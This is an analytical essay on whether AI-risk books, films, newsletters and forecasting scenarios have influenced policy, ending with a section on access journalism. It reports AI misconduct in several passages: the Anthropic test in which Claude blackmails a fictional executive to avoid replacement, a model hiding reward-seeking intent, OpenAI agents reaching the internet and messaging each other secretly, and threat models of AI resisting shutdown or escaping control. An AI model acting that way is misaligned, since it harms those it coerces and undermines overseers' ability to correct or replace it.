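3. Its subject then went on an official agenda, such as a hearing or a debate.
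4. Somebody wrote one of its proposals into a bill, regulation or treaty.
5. None of this would have happened without the book.

The last step, a change in policy, is the hardest to attribute to a book, because nobody can observe what an official would have done without reading it. Legislators hear the same argument from staff, witnesses, campaigners and newspapers, and may not know which of them was decisive. Publishers also like subjects that are already attracting interest, so a book and a bill can both be responses to the same events. Timing and unusual details provide some evidence. An official who held a view before a book came out did not get it from that book. If a bill contains a rule that only one book proposes, its drafters probably took the rule from the book or its authors.

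The film *WarGames* is close to a clear example of a work changing policy. In June 1983 President Reagan watched the film, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen, and the general reported back that the problem was worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. Government specialists had worried about the problem for years, but Reagan seems to have asked about it because of the film.

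### *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that once machines reach human-level intelligence, far more capable ones would probably follow quickly. Whatever final goal such a machine had, it would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. For example, a system built only to settle a mathematical conjecture might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware for the task. The makers of such a machine would therefore have to work out how to control it before they built it.

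Several reviewers found the book difficult to read but worth the effort. The Economist's reviewer thought it valuable even though the prospect of a second intelligent species on Earth seemed remote. The Guardian's reviewer pointed out that hopes of AI overtaking human intelligence had first been disappointed in the 1960s, but advised against dismissing the possibility. The book ranked 17th on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014.

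The most important readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ran technology companies. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it in March 2015, and Sam Altman wrote that year that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. In December 2015, Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI. If the book influenced that decision, its main practical effect may have been to help start a company that is trying to build the kind of AI Bostrom warned about. Its influence is uncertain, because Musk had told CNBC in June 2014, before the book came out, that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a technology with a potentially dangerous outcome.

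Governments made much less use of the book. Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee, but the committee was studying digital skills. In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI that discussed superintelligence and concluded that long-term concerns about it should have little impact on current policy.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a book making the case that Yudkowsky had made in a 2023 TIME essay. They argue that developers cannot choose the goals an AI system acquires in training, that a superintelligence's goals would almost certainly conflict with human survival, and that people would lose that conflict as surely as they lose at chess to the best programs. They want all countries to halt large-scale work on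 general AI, though they might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

"We tried a whole lot of things besides writing a book," Yudkowsky told ABC News in *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (Good Morning America, 2025). The book appeared on two New York Times best-seller lists dated 5 October. The lists rank books by sales but don't give sales figures, so they don't show how many people bought it, let alone how many officials read it.

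Reviewers disagreed sharply. Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, found the authors' claims credible and saw no way to avoid the outcome they described. David Shariatmadari wrote in The Guardian that the book was "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker, whose account of "technological salvation" Newport borrowed, wrote in The Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest and "just wrong". Some readers who might have been sympathetic were also critical. Clara Collier, in the effective altruist magazine Asterisk, thought the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work.

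*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares for offering "a daisy chain of thought experiments" in place of extraordinary evidence. Eleven years earlier, Ronald Bailey had written in the same magazine that Bostrom made a strong case for treating AI control as the "essential task of our age". The proposed remedies may partly explain the difference, since Bostrom asked for research, which a libertarian can easily support, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop an industry. Steven Levy of Wired thought their proposals were even less likely to happen than extinction, though he couldn't be sure they were wrong about the danger.

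Fiona Hill and R.P. Eddy, who both used to work on the White House National Security Council, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hill called it "a serious book in every respect". The book's website prints both endorsements on a page titled "Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?" They suggest that former officials read the book, but neither Hill nor Eddy was in a position to put anything into law.

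### The congressman who held up the book

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, is the clearest case of a serving legislator using the book. By mid-January 2026 he had held up a copy at a congressional hearing and recommended it, adding that the title told it all. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, an undated description of his bill from his office, cites the book's title as a summary of the risk and states that Sherman developed the bill "in consultation with" Soares.

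That is good evidence that Sherman cited the book and that it helped one of its authors to advise on legislation. But Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt, whether or not the machines are self-aware, and the bill would not impose one. It would pay for research and set up a programme at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation, and to prevent these traits. Sherman's office wants to "start spending a few million" dollars and considers a future pause unlikely.

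Sherman had also been worried for a long time. In a 2007 speech, he said that engineered intelligence might be an even more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He wondered whether scientists would create HAL, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or Data, the earnest android from *Star Trek*. The book came out 18 years later, so it can't have been the source of his fear, but it gave him a title to quote and an author to consult.

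Other members of Congress were discussing the danger before the book was published. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats" of the moment, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Representative Dusty Johnson thought what the committee heard had "scared the hell out of" many of its members. A month later Bernie Sanders said in an interview that losing control of AI was not science fiction, and that he had spoken that day to a knowledgeable person who feared it.

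Sherman's gesture prompted one observer to have Anthropic's model Claude research the views of every member of Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* counted roughly 20 members who took human-level AI seriously. Two of them, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing a race to China, which is a reason to build the technology faster. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast that carried the survey, added that Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. A search of public statements misses members who worry only in private, but four months after publication, the book had not made superintelligence a common subject in Congress.

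### The superintelligence bills of 2026

Sanders and Casar's bill comes much closer than Sherman's to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, since it would ban superintelligence in the United States and seek agreements to stop it elsewhere. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, does not mention the book. The sponsors cited that summer's incidents, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other secret messages. They also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work that became too dangerous, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

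When the bill came out three weeks later, its sponsors again relied on insiders. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported endorsements from current employees of AI companies. One was Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

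The similarity between the bill and the book does not prove much either, because the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also called for a prohibition, and Yudkowsky had demanded a worldwide halt in 2023. A more distinctive proposal would be easier to trace, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Sanders's office does not mention such a limit in its description of the bill.

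Sanders has cited shorter texts more readily. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. Their bill opens by citing warnings from Hinton, Bengio and company executives, then the pause letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025. An open letter suits this purpose better than a book because its signatures show who agrees with it.

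Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that ControlAI, the nonprofit that sponsors online videos, had drafted a bill to prevent superintelligence and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced it in the British Parliament. Such bills rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. Still, ControlAI got its proposal into a bill, and no one has shown that a proposal from a book on AI risk got that far.

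ControlAI had also been meeting politicians, and nearly half of those who did not already support its campaign signed its statement after a meeting. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse, so the meetings may have persuaded fewer than that. But the campaigners know whom they met and what those people did next, while authors rarely know which officials have read their books.

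### A book from the 1980s

The House of Lords held two debates on the control of advanced AI in January 2026. Speakers quoted Amodei, Hinton, the head of MI5 and the 2023 extinction statement, but nobody mentioned Bostrom's book or the one by Yudkowsky and Soares. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the first debate, said that his lifelong interest in the subject began with a different book, *The Silicon Idol*, by an Oxford astrophysicist. He had first spoken on the subject in the Lords in his twenties, he said, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record.

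Fairfax had read the book, cited it and raised its subject in Parliament, and he believes it started his interest. This is stronger evidence of a book's influence than any of the recent cases, although it depends on his memory of something from about forty years ago. But the book can't explain the timing of the debate. Fairfax asked his question because of a recent warning from MI5, and he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech.

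A book's influence is harder to assess when politicians do not cite it. In that debate, Baroness Foster said that modern AI systems are "grown" and not built piece by piece like a machine, and Lord Clement-Jones used the same image three weeks later. The two peers could have taken the word from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted", but the word is too common in the field to trace their use of it to the book. Researchers at Anthropic had used it earlier, and according to Hansard, Foster thanked ControlAI for its support with her second speech.

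Baroness Harding reminded the Lords of a 1984 report that did shape the law. In it, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Parliament later adopted the limit. Unlike most authors, the committee was writing at the government's request, and its rule was precise enough to put straight into a statute.

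### Books by the industry's critics

Three widely read books argue that the public should worry about something other than superintelligence. In the best-selling *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires. She says they take people's data, pay workers in Kenya very little to label disturbing material, and seek land and water for data centres in South America. Hao later corrected the book's comparison of a planned data centre's water use with that of a Chilean town, which was wrong by a factor of about a thousand because of a mix-up over units.

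Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "artificial intelligence" is mainly a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. They think people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both exaggerate what the software can do. They recommend refusing to use it where it does harm, and ridiculing the hype. Marche reviewed the book in the New York Times together with Yudkowsky and Soares's, which gives a nearly opposite warning.

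In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that programs that generate text and images are often useful, but that programs sold to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job, often don't work. On extinction, they worry more about what people will do with AI than about machines acting alone, and they recommend strengthening society's defences against particular threats.

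The same problem of timing applies to these books. The European Union's AI Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality, which closely matches the argument of *AI Snake Oil*. But the EU adopted the law a few months before the book came out. The talks Narayanan had been giving on the subject since 2019 could have influenced officials, but so could the work of many other researchers. Similarly, opposition to American data centres fits Hao's argument, but residents worried about their electricity bills had reason to object without reading her book.

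The critics' influence may also be harder to see. If an official reads *AI Snake Oil* and decides not to buy a program that predicts welfare fraud, there may be no record of the decision. A legislator who reads *The AI Con* and declines to sponsor a bill on superintelligence produces no text that could cite the book. Counting citations in bills therefore overstates the relative influence of authors who want new laws.

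Sanders shares Bender and Hanna's hostility to the power of the big technology companies, but they clearly failed to persuade him to reject the fear of extinction from AI, as they do. On 29 April 2026 he held a panel at the Capitol with American researchers and, by video, Chinese ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) quoted him describing the industry's work as "a runaway train with no brakes". In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked the event as another stage in his "descent into doomerism".

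### A name, a story and an invitation

Most of the arguments in these books first appeared in articles, papers or blog posts. A book helps partly by giving them a title. Sherman could hold up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and make its argument by reading out the cover, which would be difficult with twenty years of Yudkowsky's blog posts. But an official can also quote such a title without opening the book, so citations are weaker evidence that the book influenced policy.

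A book also gives producers and legislators a reason to invite its author. ABC News interviewed Yudkowsky in the week of publication, and Soares advised Sherman. Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* came out in 2017, spoke on Sanders's panel in April, and Sanders invited him back for the private briefing in September. But Tegmark also runs the Future of Life Institute, and the other speakers Stan lists, Hinton and Cotra, are known for their research rather than for books. Writing a book is probably not the quickest way to get such an invitation.

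Books also give authors room to tell a story. Bostrom opens with sparrows who look for an owl chick to raise as a servant and put off working out how to tame it. Tegmark begins with a team whose secret AI gradually takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares devote several chapters to an imaginary system that escapes its makers and destroys humanity.

Films make the dangers of AI even easier to imagine than books do, and legislators use them. At the hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* to explain what a rogue AI army would be. According to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he then turned directly to China's push for advanced AI, which he said "we cannot let" happen. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story to persuade every country to stop developing advanced AI, so a vivid story can convey a danger without settling what anyone should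 do about it.

The closest thing to a successor in 2026 was also a film, *The AI Doc*, the documentary that Weiss-Blatt accused of false balance. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher in the trailer, also appeared with Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI. But people can watch a trailer without seeing the film, and Sanders had been voicing the same fear since the previous summer.

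*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which stories dominate discussion of AI and which are missing. One participant, from the arts and humanities, praised the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books, which made disaster "a very easy thing to talk about", but warned that this didn't necessarily mean the greatest risk lay there.

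That is right, although an easy story is no evidence that a risk is small. Most of the scholars went further and thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. One said that human-level AI was not something "we can realistically expect to reach". They spoke more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and AI's progress since then has made that judgement much harder to defend. The study can't show whether stories changed policy, because Chubb and colleagues asked scholars for their impressions and did not examine what officials or the public had read.

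A computer scientist in the study suggested replacing "AI" with "software" to check whether a story still makes sense. A story about a robot that longs to be human fails this test, but Bostrom's central argument mostly passes, since a program could resist being switched off simply because it cannot finish its task if it stops running. A much duller story about software that wrongly flags people for welfare fraud also passes, but nobody has yet made it as easy to retell as Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl.

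## Whether newsletters, essays and scenarios have changed policy

In the spring of 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, stopped publishing his weekly newsletter, Hyperdimensional, because the White House had hired him. He said in his farewell post that he had written 75 essays in 16 months and had more than 7,500 readers. That is a small readership by the standards of a large book publisher, but Ball was soon drafting the Trump administration's main policy document on AI, a more direct role in government than Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Soares has had.

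A small newsletter can influence policy if its readers include the people who draft it, because officials have little time to develop ideas themselves. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said that the White House chief of staff could look only about ten days ahead, and that staff had to arrive with "ideas fully baked". In *AI #117*, Mowshowitz quoted the software writer Patrick McKenzie as saying that senior politicians and their staff are going to read something, so it might as well be your essay. Mowshowitz said he sometimes writes with one particular person in mind.

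Newsletters also appear quickly, whereas a book takes about a year to publish. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Five days later a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, revised its predictions in response. By 18 November *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had compared the reactions of several forecasters and their sceptics.

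The forecasters did not need an editor's approval to publish. They told readers that they had wanted to publish quickly and that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any error would change their main conclusions. A magazine editor might have held the article back until someone had checked it.

### Four newsletters and their authors' interests

The four newsletters below are for people who already follow AI closely. Subscriber counts would not show which has the most influence on policy, because one reader in a policymaker's office can matter more than thousands of others.

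Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology reporter, summarises several research papers in each issue of his newsletter Import AI, explains why he thinks they matter and adds a short piece of science fiction. Few people are better placed to tell officials which papers are important. But he has a stake in a company those officials may have to regulate, so his summaries of papers deserve more trust than his opinions on legislation.

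In his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz quotes other people at length and then replies. His readers see many arguments in their original wording, including ones he rejects, although he chooses what to quote. He considers extinction likely and wants governments to act on the risk.

Transformer, which Shakeel Hashim edits for the donor-funded Tarbell Center, is closer to ordinary journalism, with reported stories about Congress and the AI companies. Ball wrote Hyperdimensional himself and used it to develop policy proposals. He finished an essay on how private bodies could govern AI the weekend before he announced his new job.

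### *Situational Awareness* and the Manhattan Project proposal

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence might follow soon after. He expected the US government to end up running a secret project to build it before China did. He was also starting an investment firm focused on AGI.

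Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations.

The two proposals are very similar, but it is hard to confirm even that an official read the essays, which is the first of the five steps by which a text might change policy. The best-known reader Mowshowitz mentions is Ivanka Trump, who had no government post in 2024. The idea was also older than the essays. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to run such a project securely, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream.

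The commission had its own reasons to be interested. USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) is the transcript of a hearing held on 1 February, four months before the essays came out. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who made an opening statement there, also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir. In November he told the Reuters reporters Martina and Tong (2024) that "China is racing towards AGI". USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the annual report, predicted that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power, a view commissioners could have reached without reading Aschenbrenner.

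However, the commission's report of nearly 800 pages hardly mentions AGI except where it recommends racing to build it, and it offers no evidence for Helberg's claim about China. The commissioners therefore probably got the idea from outside the commission. Aschenbrenner is a plausible source, and so are the people in Silicon Valley who had been discussing it for years.

The commission's recommendation to Congress did not have the force of law. Martina and Tong noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies, and two commissioners were still trying to interest lawmakers when Axios (2025) interviewed them the following February.

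Aschenbrenner may have had a little influence on the White House. The notes to *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, mention a "Leopold Aschenbrenner-flavored" line in the administration's AI Action Plan about linking the country's data centres in a crisis. If Ball himself described the line that way, it is better evidence of influence than the commission's proposal, because he drafted the plan.

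### *AI 2027* and the vice president

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an imaginary company whose AI takes over the work of improving AI and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is the former OpenAI employee who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI race continues and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, people slow down and keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were trying to predict accurately, not to recommend anything.

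*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in a New York Times interview, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (*JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*). Vance named neither the paper nor its author, but Douthat had just published a conversation with Kokotajlo (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025), so Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

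Vance does not seem to have changed his mind much, though. He told Douthat that new technology makes workers more productive more often than it replaces them, and predicted that truck drivers would be safer and better paid. He was more worried about lonely teenagers talking to chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

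Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised that Vance took the question seriously. But American officials had been talking about competition with China for years, and Vance could have given the same answer without reading *AI 2027*. There is no sign that he followed up on the scenario the way President Reagan followed up on *WarGames*. In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he sounded more uneasy about AI than the rest of the administration, but his concerns were certain uses of it and people's habit of treating it as a person. These are much closer to his old worry about chatbots than to Kokotajlo's scenario.

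Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, which he and his co-authors run. That was almost 18 months after *AI 2027* appeared and three weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so senators had more recent reasons to invite him.

### From Hyperdimensional to the White House

Ball became an official himself, so he could shape policy without persuading one to read his work. President Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan in the first days of his term, and Ball told Lawfare that the White House brought him in largely to lead the drafting. He said in the Statecraft interview that he "held the pen" for most of the process, so he chose the wording when two agencies disagreed.

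Ball's account of the timing is the best evidence that his earlier ideas shaped the plan. He had done most of the research for it before he joined, and by late April, soon after he arrived, the draft was about 75% similar to the version the White House published in July. He then spent two and a half months negotiating with agencies, usually showing each one only the parts that concerned it. Without him, the administration would still have published a plan, but probably a noticeably different one.

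The White House also received more than 10,000 public comments, and Ball found some of them extremely useful, particularly those on electricity for data centres. Ball is describing his own importance, though the podcast's notes also call him the plan's primary staff drafter.

The plan contains more than 90 recommendations, but agencies do not have to follow them. In June 2026 Ball thought 30 to 40% of what he had hoped for had been done. He complained that officials had departed from the plan's spirit by imposing worldwide export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

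Not every good newsletter writer could have done what Ball did. Recruits had to show the White House personnel office that they could work out what the president would think about an issue. A writer who wanted to halt AI development would have struggled to pass that test. Governments tend to hire people who already share their aims, so a writer like Ball can do more to shape the details of a policy than to change its direction.

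Ball stayed for four months, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team working on the company's AI policy and internal governance. He has kept the right to publish his own views, but his employer is now relevant to how readers judge them.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

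Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, published the best-known alternative to *AI 2027* in the same month, an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They predict that AI will change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise before they can use a new technology well, and a better model does little to speed that up.

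Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and audit it, as they do with other dangerous technologies, so safety does not depend mainly on giving a superintelligence the right goals. As in their book, they favour strengthening society's defences, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations.

Vance's remarks about jobs were much closer to this essay than to the scenario he had read. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and pointed out that banks now employ more tellers than when cash machines arrived. But people have used that example for years, and he did not mention the essay. The administration had also turned against regulation in January, three months before the essay came out. It is particularly hard to show that an essay changed policy when it broadly supports what a government is already doing.

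The two sides disagree most about AI research. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company uses its own AI to build better AI, so it does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt anything. If real companies can do the same, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a sudden jump in capability. METR's estimate from November 2026 is therefore a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than the success of any one product would be.

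### Why a dated story feels likely

A forecast that AI will be "transformative" is so vague that it is hard to prove wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave dates, test scores and sums of money so that anyone could check their predictions later, but such details can also make a story seem more likely than it is.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but the second group's estimate was more than three times as high because the invasion gave people a reason to imagine relations being suspended.

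Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen: AI automates programming, then research, then becomes superintelligent, turns out to have goals its makers did not intend, and escapes their control. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

Even if a reader finds every step convincing, the whole story is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding exact dates makes it even less likely to be right.

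The chance of the final disaster could be higher than 33%, because it could also happen in other ways. If it still had a 30% chance of happening when the scenario failed, the total would be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53%. A sceptic can mislead people with the same arithmetic by dividing a danger into many steps and ignoring every other route to it.

The title *AI 2027* caused a related misunderstanding. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, still thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

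Scenarios are safer for testing a policy, because the story doesn't have to be likely. The AI Futures Project's later work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, imagines the United States and China opening their AI research to each other to prevent a race. Lawfare calls this approach "scenario scrutiny", working through in detail how a proposal might operate. If the plan fails even in a story its supporters wrote, it probably needs changing.

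### How the dates have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been slower than they predicted. On quantitative measures, it was about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The best score on a well-known programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, not the 85% they expected. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company did. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, much as predicted.

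They graded their own predictions, and the result depended partly on how they averaged the grades. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones, gave 75%, even before the update. They also admitted an error in a graph published with the scenario, which showed the length of programming tasks AI could manage, measured by the time a person would need. Progress was on schedule according to their original model, but only two-thirds as fast as the graph showed.

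Their forecasts first moved later than 2027 and then came back.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates programming, then becomes superintelligent | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| February 2026 | AI fully automates programming | Kokotajlo's median 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AI fully automates programming | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
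| August 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | All the authors of the update think 2027 likely |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not exactly comparable. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved them only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but said that their earlier method, based on the length of tasks AI could do, had "huge weaknesses".

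In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate, which put real progress five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, although they had presented that scenario only as a prediction.

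Their figure depends heavily on METR's. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explained that METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that scores on a combined set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

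METR said the 80% was very uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the 1.9 could have been from 1.1 to 2.9, and with 1.1 the same calculation gives less than 1.1. METR also concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

The November revision is therefore a serious warning, but it does not yet show that *AI 2027* was right. The February grading covered the whole industry in 2025, while METR studied one company's recent progress, so both could be right. The forecasters will be able to check their main prediction, which is about 2027, within 13 months. An official who read only the original scenario, as Vance may have done, would not know that the forecasters later judged it too fast and, nine months after that, possibly too slow.

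## How reporters depend on AI companies and safety advocates for news

Anthropic let METR's staff study internal data for 11 weeks, so METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Reporters seldom get such access. AI companies control the most capable models and the test results, and they employ the people who know what went wrong, so a reporter usually needs someone's cooperation to write about any of these. Reporting that depends on the continued cooperation of the people it covers is called access journalism.

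In a typical exchange, a company's press office offers a few reporters an interview or an early copy of a new model or test result if they agree to hold their stories until a set hour. The reporters get time to read and a head start on their competitors, while the company gets several stories on the same morning, based mainly on its own account. Reporters know without being threatened that they may not hear from the press office next time if an article annoys the company.

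Safety advocates give reporters help that AI companies' press offices won't. They introduce reporters to unhappy employees, pass on documents, find experts who can speak on television that afternoon, and publish open letters when the subject is already in the news. In return, they hope reporters will adopt their explanation of what a company did. Insiders can also bargain with reporters directly, as Jacob Coxon did when he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive. The Information's newsletter headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* shows how attractive inside knowledge is, even though Coxon had revealed little that was new.

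### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025), a long report on its own tests of two new models, including Claude Opus 4. One test made headlines around the world. Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. In many runs it threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

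The Jerusalem Post explained that the company was simulated and the executive fictional, but it misleadingly reported blackmail and similar misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". Anthropic got the 96% by running a single scenario many times, so the figure measures how often Claude chose blackmail in a situation designed to tempt it, not how many kinds of situation led to blackmail.

Gulf News' headline, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, did not mention that the blackmail happened in a test with a fictional company, an invented victim and a threat of replacement. Someone who read only the headline could think that Claude had been blackmailing its users. The article itself was too reassuring. Gulf News reported that Anthropic claimed to have "fully removed" the behaviour from newer models, while on its research blog Anthropic more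 cautiously described "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests.

Anthropic's researchers later used a similar scenario to study what happens inside a model, and it made news again. Blockport's headline, *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated*, gives almost as little context as Gulf News's, but the article's first sentence explains that the model was an unreleased version put under pressure in a laboratory and that the victim was fictional. IBTimes UK covered another Anthropic study in the same way. Its headline, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, continued with "AI Was Hiding Dangerous Intent 70% of the Time", and only the article explained that this was one experimental model.

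The blackmail test is useful even if news stories leave out its conditions. Like a car crash test, it is staged, but a model that resorts to blackmail in a test might do so in a real office. Readers still need to know that it was a test. Anthropic gained attention and a reputation for candour from the story, and publishers gained a very clickable headline. The report was public, and Anthropic later published code for experiments of this kind, so reporters could have asked an independent researcher to rerun one without the threat that the model would be replaced and see how the result changed.

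### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper's May 2024 reporting on OpenAI for Vox began with a secret document she had obtained, the agreement the company gave to departing employees. In a passage that Willison quoted on his blog, she wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company "for the rest of their lives". Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

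*Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (AllSides, 2024) reports that former OpenAI employees had to choose between possibly millions of dollars and the freedom to criticise the company. A separation letter gave them 60 days to decide. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

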